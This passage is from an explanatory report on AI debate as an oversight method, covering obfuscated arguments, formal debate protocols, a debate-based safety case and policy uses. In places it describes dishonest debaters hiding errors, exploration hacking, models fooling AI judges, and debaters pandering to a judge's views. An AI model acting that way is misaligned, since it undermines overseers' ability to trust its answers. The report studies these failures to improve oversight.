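Small doubts add up quickly in an argument of that size. If a judge is 99 percent sure of each of 30 independent steps, the chance that all of them are right is 74 percent, but it falls to 29 percent if the judge is 96 percent sure of each. In the honest arguments, the widest gap between the two debaters' probabilities for a final claim was about 100 percent against 96 percent. A judge who knows little physics is unlikely to be able to tell which of those figures is better.

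If judges accept an argument until someone identifies the faulty step, a dishonest debater can win with an obfuscated argument. Shifting the burden of proof, so that judges reject an argument whenever the opponent insists it contains an error, would instead let a dishonest opponent defeat any long argument.

A commenter on the post suggested holding a second debate about whether the first argument was obfuscated. Someone replied that an expert may sense that an argument is suspicious without being able to explain why. A person who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean, but that feeling is hard to defend to a layperson. Experts have such intuitions only in fields they know. Barnes told AXRP that she might find an argument about mechanics fishy, but would have no idea what a reasonable argument in quantum physics looked like.

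The judge also cannot reject an argument for differing from the reasoning that first led the debater to the answer. An honest expert often reaches an answer through shortcuts and has to build a much longer argument for someone who does not share them.

Another commenter proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, so that each can quote the other's unsupported statements. This works only when the arguments are short enough to write out. Barnes and Christiano observe that, in that case, an AI model trained to imitate a human judge could check every step without any debate.

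Checking steps at random has a similar limit. If one of 1,024 steps is wrong, the judge would have to check 512 for an even chance of finding the error. Random checks are useful if the argument is small or robust, meaning that its conclusion would be wrong only if many steps were. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted with these two kinds of argument, but they believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind.

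Their explanation is that experts often know more than they can prove to a layperson. An expert may be justifiably 90 percent confident in an answer because a method has worked on hundreds of similar problems. To defend that confidence in a debate, the expert would have to go through those problems one by one, most of which they have probably forgotten. An AI system that has learned a pattern from a huge amount of data has the same difficulty. It may well be right, but its honest argument will be long and hard to check, just like a dishonest one.

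### How common such arguments might be

The evidence that people can build obfuscated arguments comes mainly from the team that built them. A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post asked whether the finding was peculiar to physics and whether other experts had tried to find the errors. The reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. A few months later, Barnes said on the AXRP podcast that the team had made a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them", and that other people should not necessarily believe the result on that basis. She was still pessimistic and thought the problem made debate much less powerful than the team had hoped.

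The choice of subject may have made the problem look worse than it usually is. *Thinking Physics* is a collection of counterintuitive puzzles, and someone who can solve one in one way may be unable to assess a different approach. Physicists who had practiced on such puzzles for a few weeks might have found the errors. The debaters also had to settle everything in words, even though melting an actual ice cube would have answered the question. But people are not necessarily good at building obfuscated arguments, and an AI system trained to win debates might become much better at it.

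Another commenter thought that most real bad arguments are of a different kind. In the disputes people care about most, each side starts from its own assumptions and can explain away any objection, so the two sides never get as far as comparing the steps of their arguments. If that is right, obfuscated arguments would play a smaller part in political disagreements than in physics, but debate would still have trouble resolving the political ones.

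One commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a post about the mathematics of debate, made a more hopeful suggestion. An obfuscated argument has to spread its error thinly over many steps without contradicting itself. This is easy with prime factors, but the commenter suspected that it is often difficult, and that researchers might learn to recognize when it is possible.

A reply distinguished strong cases of obfuscated arguments from weak ones. Weak cases are common, because whenever someone asks for the best option, the first debater can offer the best one found so far while knowing that a longer search would probably find a better one. An opponent with more time can find that better option, so the judge can run the debate twice, giving more resources to a different side each time, and see whether the answer changes. Factoring is an extreme case because a debater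 makes no progress until they find a factor, so a little more time does not help.

Researchers have since designed rules meant to make obfuscation a losing strategy. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a notable example, though its guarantee depends on certain assumptions about how stable the argument is. Barnes praised the mathematics but wrote that the paper should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She called for more work on making debate succeed in practice.

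### An illustration from policy advice

No experiment has tested obfuscated arguments in policy advice, so this example is hypothetical. A government is deciding whether to build a high-speed railway. One AI adviser presents a cost-benefit model with 400 assumptions, from passenger numbers to the price of steel, and concludes that the benefits will be 1.2 times the costs. A second AI adviser has studied hundreds of similar projects and is confident that this one will lose money, but cannot say which assumption is wrong.

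Suppose the true ratio is 0.8, and 40 of the assumptions are multiplied together to estimate the benefits. If each of the 40 is just 1 percent too high, the estimate will be 49 percent too high (1.01⁴⁰ is about 1.49), enough to raise the ratio from 0.8 to 1.2. No official would reject a passenger forecast because it might be 1 percent too high.

A few large errors could escape notice too. If 3 of the 400 assumptions are badly wrong and the minister's staff check 20 at random, they have about a 14 percent chance of finding any of them. Otherwise, they will report that everything they checked was fine.

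If the model were sound, a dishonest second adviser could make the same objection, that such projects usually fail and there must be an error somewhere. The minister would read much the same debate in both cases and would have no good way to tell which adviser to believe.

Some bad advice is easier for an opponent to expose than the railway model, which has no single phrase that an opponent could point to as the problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes how Robert Moses, an unelected New York official, gained enormous power by drafting laws with a few key phrases that legislators did not notice when they passed the laws. An opponent who knew as much about drafting laws as Moses did could have pointed to those phrases, and the legislators could have read them.

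The minister could still ask how robust the conclusion is without knowing which assumptions are wrong. If lowering ten of the multiplied figures by 3 percent each brings the ratio from 1.2 to below 0.9, the model does not establish that the railway is worth building, even if the adviser is honest. The minister would then need other evidence, such as what comparable railways cost and how many people use them.

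## Mathematical results on what a judge can verify through debate

The most useful theorems about debate also depend mainly on how well a conclusion survives errors in its assumptions. Theorists have proved that, under ideal conditions, a judge who checks very little can settle questions far too large to work through. The first theorem, from 2018, assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Later theorems allow more realistic debaters but limit the kinds of argument they can use. All of them assume that the judge answers small questions correctly.

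### How theorists model the judge

Theorists replace the judge with an oracle, an imaginary source that answers one small yes-or-no question at a time. The debaters are algorithms that can see the oracle's answers but not how it reaches them. A protocol is a set of rules for who says what, which questions go to the oracle and who wins.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of an AI system that reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions for the review are the program the system has to carry out. Whether a study has a clear methodological flaw is a matter of judgment, so that question goes to the oracle.

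In a good protocol, the honest debater can win, or at least win much more often than not, whatever the other debater does. The honest debater is Alice if her answer is right and Bob if it is wrong. Theorists count how many questions the oracle has to answer and how much computing the honest debater needs. Each question to the oracle stands for some of a real person's time, so the number of questions should stay small even when the full argument is very long.

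Computer scientists already had methods that let one powerful but untrusted speaker prove the result of a huge calculation to a weak checker. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems behind these methods are false for calculations that consult a black box. Having two speakers compete avoids this problem, which is a mathematical reason to want a second adviser.

### What perfect debaters could prove

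Irving and colleagues proved that optimal debate lets an efficient judge decide every problem in PSPACE. An efficient judge is one whose running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. A computer could try every line of play one at a time, reusing the same memory, but it would never finish in practice.

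An efficient judge working alone can decide only the problems in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. If a single speaker can offer a solution for the judge to check, the judge can decide the problems in NP, such as whether a very large Sudoku puzzle has a solution. Debate with many rounds lets the judge decide the problems in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

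The debaters can settle such problems by repeatedly halving a calculation. Suppose Alice claims that a calculation of a billion steps ends in "yes." She states what the computer's memory contains at the halfway point. If her final answer is false, at least one half contains an error, and Bob picks a half that does. They repeat this with the half he picked, and after 30 rounds only one step is left, which the judge can check.

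The theorem gives little assurance about debates between real AI systems, because it requires both debaters to play perfectly. Alice has to know the contents of the memory at step 500 million, and Bob has to know which half contains the error. A computer can manage a billion steps, but many PSPACE problems need more steps than any computer could perform. If the debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest one can use an obfuscated argument, whose error the honest one cannot find.

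### Writing out the whole argument

In doubly-efficient debate, neither the judge nor the honest debater needs an unrealistic amount of computing power. In the simplest version, Alice writes out her argument in steps a person could check given enough time. Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the number of questions to the oracle does not grow with the length of the argument. The honest side can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

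One of the paper's examples is drafting a law. Misplaced commas have cost governments and companies millions of dollars, but having experts read every line of every draft would be very expensive. Under this protocol, one AI system would draft a 400-page bill and explain each clause, another would name the clause it considers faulty, and an expert would examine that clause.

People often disagree about whether a clause or a study is flawed, so the researchers also let the oracle's answers vary at random. In the caffeine review, Alice might predict that three-quarters of people would say a study has a clear flaw. If Bob disputes this, a sample of people are asked whether the study has a clear flaw, and Alice wins if the share who say it does is close enough to her prediction.

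This version works only if small changes in such shares have a limited effect on the final answer. If every share moves by at most 1 percentage point, the probability of the final answer must move by less than K points, for some number K. The number of human judgments then grows with K², not with the length of the argument. Even with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol imply roughly 20 million human judgments on the one disputed step. The constants in such proofs are usually far larger than necessary, but this protocol is not a practical plan.

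A more basic limitation is that the theorem requires everything to be written down, so it does not apply when an honest adviser knows more than it can prove to a layperson.

### How little the judge has to read

A judge needs to read very little of a debate if the debaters are willing to write at any length. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) a judge can inspect and still be certain of deciding correctly.

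Suppose the dispute is about a calculation with s elementary operations. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob writes the number of an operation whose result he says is wrong. The judge reads the log₂ s bits of that number, then three more bits for Alice's result and the operation's two inputs. The total is log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a calculation of about a million operations.

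The main theorem is that, for questions of any length n, the problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits of the debate transcript proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a fixed hint of polynomial length for each length of question. So any problem that an efficient debate can settle can also be settled by a debate in which the judge reads almost none of the transcript.

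Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a question a million bits long would take only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. But that figure is the minimum for any question whose answer depends on all of its bits, and their general bound is a multiple of it. If checking the debate in the ordinary way took n³ operations, the bound would be 63 bits, which is still few.

This theorem again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which operation is wrong, so the theorem offers no protection against obfuscated arguments. Bits are also a poor measure of human effort. A minister asked to check one line of an economic model may need an hour of explanation to understand that line.

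### Winning without finding the error

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant to let an honest debater defeat an argument without finding the error in it. Alice is the prover, who gives an answer and defends it. Bob is the estimator, who only states probabilities. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward that is larger, on average, the more probable Bob considers her answer.
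2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. An agreed rule combines them into a new probability for the claim.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference on average, and Bob loses it. If it differs in the other direction, she loses and he gains.
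5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with higher stakes.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides the last, smallest claim. Alice and Bob settle their final bet by comparing Bob's probability with the judge's answer.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. In an ordinary recursive debate, Bob would have to pick the false one. In this protocol, he can say that each subclaim is 90 percent likely to be true but that one of the ten is certainly false, which makes the conclusion false. Alice can win only by showing that one of his figures is wrong. If she bets that 90 percent is too low for a subclaim, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so her average gain is zero.

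Bob cannot safely lie either. Suppose a claim is true because two subclaims are both true, and Bob gives the claim only 60 percent. Alice bets that this is too low. If Bob then gives the subclaims honest probabilities, the combined figure rises to nearly 100 percent and he loses about 0.4. If he sticks to 60 percent overall, he must give at least one subclaim 80 percent or less. Alice moves the debate to that subclaim and bets again. Bob's error has shrunk from 40 points to 20, but the stakes have doubled, so he still faces the loss. Eventually the judge answers a claim directly, and Bob loses the bet.

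Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can always secure a certain minimum reward if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable (explained below). If she is often wrong, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward below that minimum. In training, researchers could therefore use Alice's average reward to check whether she had learned to answer correctly.

The guarantee covers averages over many questions, so the judge may still reward a wrong answer to a particular question. The proof shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists, and it builds that strategy with a procedure that needs the true answers. Nobody would have those answers, so training would have to find the strategy. The theorem's limit on how much computing Bob needs includes a factor that grows from 64 for two subclaims per round to over a billion for ten.

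### The stability condition

The theorem published in 2025 was wrong because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the error and are now co-authors of the paper. The corrected version, from July 2026, limits the chance that each subclaim, taken on its own, is wrong.

Let z be the list of correct answers to the subclaims, and let M be the rule that combines them into an answer to the main claim. Let z′ be a random list of answers in which each answer has a probability of at most ε of differing from the correct one. The errors can be related to one another in any way. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε > 0 and every such z′,

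P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρ × ε.

The condition is that if each subclaim has at most a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ percent chance. When ρ is small, a small or hidden set of errors is unlikely to overturn the conclusion. The condition has to hold at every split that might come up in the debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of judging whether a drug works by what most studies find. If 66 of 99 studies favor the drug, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrong to overturn the majority. That is about a quarter of them, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 of the 99 favor it, one error is enough, and ρ is 50.

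| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies favor the drug, and the majority decides | 17 | about 4 |
| 50 of 99 studies favor the drug, and the majority decides | 1 | 50 |
| 4 conditions must all hold | 1 | 4 |
| 40 conditions must all hold | 1 | 40 |

A short argument is therefore not a problem, even if every part of it has to be right. An argument that needs four conditions to hold is about as stable as one that needs a two-thirds majority of studies.

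If Alice knows only unstable arguments for a true answer, Bob can defeat her by giving many of her subclaims slightly low probabilities. The protocol then rejects good advice but does not accept bad advice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this acceptable because people's judgments are imprecise and nobody should trust a conclusion that depends on dozens of them all being exactly right. They suggest using proof-checking software for mathematical subclaims, which do have to be exactly right, and debate for the rest.

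They expect most scientific and legal arguments to be stable. That seems reasonable for questions decided by the weight of evidence, such as whether most comparable railways have lost money. It is less plausible for drafting laws, the example in the 2023 paper, because one misplaced comma can ruin an otherwise perfect bill.

### Checking subclaims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer protocol that requires even less of Bob. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and gives an answer to each. Bob calculates ρ from her answers and the rule that combines them. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate moves to that subclaim. After d rounds, the judge answers the remaining claim, and Alice loses if her answer differs from the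 judge's.

An honest Alice always wins if she can answer every subclaim and keep ρ within the limit at every split. If her original answer is false, she loses each debate with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever her strategy. With the 66 favorable studies, there is one round and ρ is about 4, so checking one study at random has about a 1 in 4 chance of exposing a false claim. Eleven such checks would expose it about 96 percent of the time.

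The number of debates needed rises quickly with the number of rounds. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, a single debate exposes a false answer at least 1 time in 64, so about 190 debates are enough for a 95 percent chance of exposing it. That is still far less work than following every branch, which would mean checking nearly a million claims if each split produced 99 subclaims.

This protocol has two advantages over prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee applies to each individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob needs to know how the subclaims support the conclusion, but not whether any of them is true. His role is closer to an auditor's than a debater's, since he never has to make a counterargument.

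Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better under the same assumptions, so they call theirs instance-optimal. If ρ is at least 4 at every split in a three-round argument, Bob and the judge together must ask the oracle at least 58 questions to be right 95 percent of the time. The proof treats human judgment as a black box and assumes that every branch ends in a different question. Under those assumptions, clever splitting cannot make a long chain of reasoning much easier to check. For example, halving a chain of 1,024 steps ten times gives ρ = 2 at each split, and multiplying these together gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, the original number of steps.

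A judge may not need a second speaker if the argument is stable enough. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies protocols in which a single speaker convinces the judge. According to Li and colleagues, the result applies when the conclusion would survive errors in a small share of the oracle's answers, or when those answers follow a simple algebraic pattern. The first condition matters more for policy advice, because human judgments are unlikely to follow such a pattern. If an adviser's argument is robust in this way, a leader might need only that adviser and a way to check its claims.

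### What the theorems need from a human judge

In these theorems, whatever the oracle answers counts as true, so if people share a mistaken belief, even a perfect protocol will lead to the conclusion that follows from it. Relying on debate in practice also requires showing that real judges are close enough to the ideal one.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl and colleagues, outlines a safety case for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and has learned to be honest through prover-estimator debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The sketch starts from an imaginary debate in which the debaters pursue every argument and counterargument and people judge every branch. It assumes that this exhaustive debate would mostly reach the truth, and that a real debate, which follows only one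 branch, would give nearly the same answers.

Debate can tolerate random errors by human judges, which should average out over training, but not many systematic ones. Random errors matter more to someone who uses debate to settle a single question. If a judge errs on 2 percent of claims, an honest Alice who has to win all 190 debates in the example above would lose at least one about 98 percent of the time. Asking several people to judge each claim would largely fix random errors, but not systematic ones.

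The experiments give good reason to doubt that systematic errors are rare. Rhetorical style swayed judges of the detective stories, and most judges who were confidently wrong about COVID-19 stayed wrong after a debate. But those judges read whole debates, while the judge in the theorems answers one narrow question at the end, which people may do much more reliably. Buhl and colleagues note that most experiments have used simple debates with little recursion, so there is not much evidence either way.

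The sketch also relies on AI models to stand in for human judges during training, because people cannot judge enough debates. In the COVID-19 experiment, GPT-4o often failed to match the verdicts of the people it imitated. This is not encouraging, although GPT-4o might imitate an average judge better than it imitated those individuals.

Prover-estimator debate is also vulnerable to shifting definitions, like those of "the iceberg" in the physics debates. It does not include cross-examination, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim would not notice the shift. Buhl and colleagues hope that future protocols will combine prover-estimator debate with cross-examination.

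Training also has to lead the debaters to their best strategies. A debater might deliberately avoid a strong argument so that training does not reinforce it, which is known as exploration hacking. There is no reliable way to rule this out yet. A simpler problem appeared in the experiments with AI judges, where some critics learned to condemn every solution. Those debates used different rules, so they do not contradict the theorems, but they show that training can end up far from honest play. Nobody has measured whether the arguments people actually use are stable.

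Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques." Even if every gap in it were closed, it would cover only uses in which a few mistakes do little harm. A government might be able to rely on it when using debate to review thousands of small purchases, but not when deciding whether to launch a military strike. The argument also excludes questions that involve value judgments, as most questions that reach a cabinet do.

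## How political questions differ from the questions tested

The experiments so far have tested whether judges can find an answer that somebody already knows. A cabinet's choice of policy depends on facts, but also on guesses about the future and on what its members care about. Debate could therefore improve the cabinet's grasp of the facts without changing its choice.

### One policy question in four parts

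A government is deciding whether to raise the pension age from 65 to 67. Its ministers could disagree about four kinds of thing:

| Part of the question | Example | When anyone could know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Present facts | What share of 65-year-olds have a job? | Now |
| Forecasts | How many people will be over 65 in 2045? | In 2045 |
| Causal estimates | How many people would work longer because of the change? | Never exactly, because nobody can observe the same country without the change |
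| Value weights | How much hardship is a given saving worth? | No measurement would settle it |

Debate experiments with human judges have mostly tested questions about existing facts. Some of the COVID-19 claims were causal, such as whether a drug improves patients' prognosis, but doctors can test such a claim by giving the drug to a random half of their patients. The effects of raising the pension age are harder to test because a country cannot easily raise it for only a random half of its workers.

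The four parts also overlap. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) urged social scientists to test debate with people in every role, because AI systems could not yet argue well enough. They pointed out that values are entangled with many facts, and that nobody can cleanly separate them when building an AI model. The same is true of pensions. To count the people who would suffer hardship, someone first has to decide whether a healthy 66-year-old who hates his job is one of them.

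### When better facts would change the decision

Suppose a higher pension age would save $10 billion a year by one estimate and $5 billion by another. People too ill or worn out to keep working would lose $6 billion a year. The judge multiplies that loss by a weight, w, the number of dollars of public savings he or she would give up to spare these people one dollar of loss. If w = 2, for example, their losses count double.

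The judge favors the higher pension age if the saving is more than 6w:

| Judge's weight on hardship | If the saving is 10 | If the saving is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0.5 (hardship counts as 3) | Raise the age | Raise the age |
| w = 1.2 (hardship counts as 7.2) | Raise the age | Keep it at 65 |
| w = 2 (hardship counts as 12) | Keep it at 65 | Keep it at 65 |

The two estimates lead a judge to different decisions only if the judge's w is between 5/6 and 10/6 (about 0.83 and 1.67). Even a perfect debate about the saving would not change any other judge's decision.

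Real debates are imperfect, which narrows the range further. Suppose a judge initially thinks the two estimates are equally likely and knows that debates lead to the right one 88 percent of the time, the accuracy Khan and colleagues measured on hidden stories. If the debate favors the lower estimate, the judge should expect a saving of 0.88 × 5 + 0.12 × 10, or 5.6. If it favors the higher one, the judge should expect 9.4. The debate can then affect the decision only if w is between 0.93 and 1.57. At 70 percent accuracy, as on the COVID-19 claims, the range is 1.08 to 1.42.

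Nobody knows how many politicians have weights in the middle. A minister whose party has promised never to touch the pension age will act as if w were very large, so a debate about savings would not change that minister's decision. But a few undecided members can determine a close vote, so debate might matter even if it changes few minds.

A debate might also change w, for instance if a debater describes what two more years of work would do to a roofer's back. Accuracy scores cannot show whether such a change is an improvement.

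### No answer key

Irving and Askell explain why researchers have tested debate mostly on questions unlike political ones. Debate is meant for questions where there is no other source of truth, but on those questions nobody can measure whether it led to the correct answer. They recommend starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and moving gradually toward value-laden ones. Their requirements for a good experiment include known answers and, ideally, realistic tasks, but they warn that the requirements conflict.

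Later researchers faced the same conflict. Elasky and colleagues ultimately want debate to work on tasks like research proposals, but they tested it on programming and logic because on the harder tasks they could not have told whether the judge's verdicts were right.

Without an answer key, judges get no score and no feedback. The lack of feedback may not make them much less accurate, since Khan and colleagues' judges did well without any after their initial training. Having no answer key is more dangerous if debaters learn to exploit the judge. In the Google DeepMind experiments, the researchers could tell that a model was fooling the AI judge only because they had the correct answers. A government without those answers would see only that ministers were increasingly satisfied with the advice.

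Judges in experiments can also take a lie as a sign that the debater is probably defending the wrong answer, a shortcut that works less well in politics. Michael and colleagues asked their judges to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. The judges came to rule firmly against any debater caught in an obvious lie, although nobody had told them to. That makes sense when one side has to defend a falsehood, but in politics people often exaggerate in support of good policies too.

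### Results that arrive years later

The outcome of a forecast often becomes known too late to help the judge who relied on it. A government that raises the pension age now will know in 2040 what it spent on pensions, but not what it would have spent otherwise. If it instead leaves the age at 65, it will never find out whether the predicted saving was right. Either way, most of the ministers will have left office by 2040, so they cannot learn from their mistakes as judges can in an experiment where they see the answer after each debate.

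The delay also weakens recursive debate. A dispute about the saving could narrow to a claim about how many 66-year-old nurses will still be working in 2040. That claim is small and precise, but nobody can check it now.

### Two answers that may both be wrong

In the controlled experiments with human judges, exactly one of the two answers was correct, so a judge who found a serious flaw in one could safely choose the other. But a flaw in a plan to raise the pension age from 65 does not show that 65 is the right age.

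Suppose a third plan raises the age but exempts people who have spent decades in heavy manual work, saving 8 and causing hardship of 2. Even if raising the age for everyone saves the full 10, the third plan is better for any judge whose w is above 0.5, and it is better than doing nothing for any judge whose w is below 4. If the debaters argue only for raising the age for everyone or leaving it alone, every judge whose w is between 0.5 and 4 will get a worse policy than the third plan, whichever side wins.

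Letting debaters choose their own answers, as in the original game, would partly solve this, because a debater gains by proposing a plan that is hard to attack. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters who answer real users' questions might need to ask the judge for information before committing to an answer. On pensions, w would be the most useful thing to ask about.

Sometimes the best answer is that the question is a close call. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, gave five AI models questions on which people disagree, including moral dilemmas, table manners and American immigration policy. When the models answered directly and could call a question debatable, they were fairly neutral. They were much more likely to take a stance when they acted as judges or debaters, even though the researchers allowed ties. Human judges might be more willing to declare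 a tie, but a minister who learns only which side won could easily think that side's case was stronger than it was.

Irving and Askell are less worried about unresolved disagreements, because they think inaction is usually a safe fallback. If an AI system finds that a question depends on a dispute between people, it can hand the question back to them for further discussion. This is good advice when a decision might be catastrophic. But keeping the pension age at 65 is also a policy, and in the example it costs the government $5 billion to $10 billion a year.

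### No certified text

Khan and colleagues' judges could trust any quotation that the software had verified, because the story was the only source of truth. For part of the pension question, software could similarly check debaters' figures, such as the employment rate of 65-year-olds, against official statistics. For causal estimates, however, each side can accurately quote a genuine study, and the judge still has to decide which study to believe. That task is closer to the one in the COVID-19 experiment, so the 70 percent accuracy there is probably a better guide to accuracy on political facts than the 88 percent in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

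A little certified evidence can still help judges spot a false argument. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate about how fast quantum computers could solve one kind of logic problem. Each debater could truthfully quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and anything else they wrote could be a lie. The honest debater quoted a sentence saying that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1, then showed that the opponent's method broke this rule. Everyone who judged the debate identified the liar. Similarly, in a debate about pensions, an undisputed population table could expose a false forecast that assumed more workers than the country will have.

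### A judge with interests and supporters

A minister may have political reasons to reject a correct estimate, whereas the people who judged the detective stories had nothing to gain from getting the culprit wrong. If most of the party's voters are close to retirement, a minister who becomes convinced that the saving is $10 billion may still vote against the change. Then debate has improved the minister's beliefs but not the decision. The minister also has a reason to look harder for flaws in an unwelcome estimate, so debate might not improve the beliefs much either. Experiments that pay judges only for accuracy cannot measure either effect.

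Debaters may also adapt to what the judge wants to hear. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested this on 145 questions without a correct answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They first asked four AI models for their own views, repeating and rewording each question and dropping any question that a model answered inconsistently. They then described to each model a judge likely to hold the opposite view, told it that it would have to persuade that judge, and let it choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely did so when they were given no description of the judge.

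If two AI advisers know a minister's opinions and can choose their own positions, they might both agree with the minister. Assigning them opposite positions prevents this, but then someone has to decide which two positions the minister will hear.

### Giving the verdict to an AI judge

One way to avoid a judge with supporters is to use a language model instead of a politician. In *LLM-judged policy debates*, the economist Robin Hanson (2026) proposes that language models judge debates about policy. He argues that experts often know details that conflict with the usual view of a policy, but that people accuse them of political bias for saying so. Language models have also learned most of these details, but they repeat the usual view unless someone points out the conflict. He thinks that, at least for now, people are much less likely to accuse a model of bias.

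In his draft procedure, two debaters and the model each first state a position in under 100 words, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100. Each debater then submits an analysis of up to about 2,000 words that cites expert sources. The model replies with its own analysis and an updated position. After three such cycles, it gives its verdict.

Hanson adds that everyone might agree beforehand to use one framework, such as economic efficiency, to avoid arguing about the choice each time. In the pension example, this would roughly mean setting w to 1, since standard efficiency analysis counts a dollar the same whoever receives it. The answer would then depend only on whether the saving is $10 billion or $5 billion. But a minister who thinks hardship should count double would have no reason to accept the result.

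One reader of the post objected that debaters would win with "magic phrases" that manipulate the model. Another thought the last speaker would have a major advantage because language models quickly agree with whatever they read last. A third denied that people see the models as impartial. This reader argued that all sides already accuse them of bias, and that nobody can refute the accusation because nobody can trace how a model reached its verdict.

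Some evidence supports the worry about the last speaker. When debaters took turns in the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, the AI judge significantly favored the second speaker in five of the six model pairings. Hanson's draft would largely avoid this if each debater had to submit a text before seeing the other's.

It may be harder to change the model's answer. In the same experiment, the AI judge chose the same side of a given question about 85 percent of the time, whichever models were arguing. Radharapu and colleagues also found that AI judges tended to keep their initial stance after a debate. Hanson's procedure is useful only if the model gives up the conventional view when debaters show it contrary evidence. He thinks three cycles should be enough, but he reports no trial. Still, expert findings might move a model more on economic policy than on moral dilemmas.

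### Two debaters built from one model

In most experiments with AI debaters, the two sides were copies of the same model. This does little harm when they argue about a hidden story, because the story supplies the facts. On a political question, both copies draw heavily on what they learned in training, so they may share a bias or overlook the same thing.

Competition cannot expose a weakness that neither copy recognizes. Suppose both copies believe, from reading the same articles, that nearly everyone will keep working until the new pension age. In fact, many builders and nurses will move onto disability benefits, which reduces the saving from 10 to 5. The copies might argue about fairness while both accept that the saving is 10. A judge whose w is 1.2 would then raise the pension age, and would feel more confident in that choice after hearing both sides.

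It can also be hard to keep AI models in real disagreement. Carro and colleagues (2026) made debaters stick to one general picture because they worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise converge on the same view and express it in different words.

*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) found something similar in simulated political debates. The researchers had a language model play 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, each with an invented life story. The characters discussed gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, and regularly rated how serious each problem was from 0 to 10. For comparison, the researchers created a character whose only instruction was "You are an American" and took its ratings as the model's own view.

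The partisan characters' ratings moved toward the model's own view, even when the neutral character took no part. Two Republican characters talking to each other also became more moderate, whereas real people often become more extreme when they talk to like-minded others. When the researchers retrained a model on a partisan character's answers, the other characters' views also shifted toward that character's politics.

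This study used older and much weaker models, including GPT-3.5, and did not reward the characters for winning. A debater rewarded for winning would probably hold its position better. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) attributes such shifts partly to the makeup of the group and partly to the model's bias. For policy advice, the more worrying possibility is that debaters defend opposite conclusions but share the assumptions behind them, which ratings of this kind would not reveal.

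#### Whether different models would help

A government could use models from two companies instead. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or a basic design, so using different developers should help. But more accurate models also made more similar errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend after correcting for how often two accurate models agree because both are right. Models from different companies may therefore become less independent as they improve.

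Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much correlated errors reduce the information a group of AI judges provides. They found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two of their ten judges, and estimate that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for equally correlated errors, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), gives the same figure. By that formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would provide less information than five independent ones.

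More discussion between copies does not seem to solve the problem. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes panels of AI agents that used the same model and the same evidence to decide whether that evidence supported a set of statements. The second round of discussion added little new, and the agents mostly adjusted their earlier judgments. The paper recommends independent evidence or different models. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites similar earlier findings, including one that an AI judge can favor a debater built from the same model as itself. A government that uses an AI system to summarize or score a debate should probably choose one unrelated to either debater.

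#### The side the model agrees with

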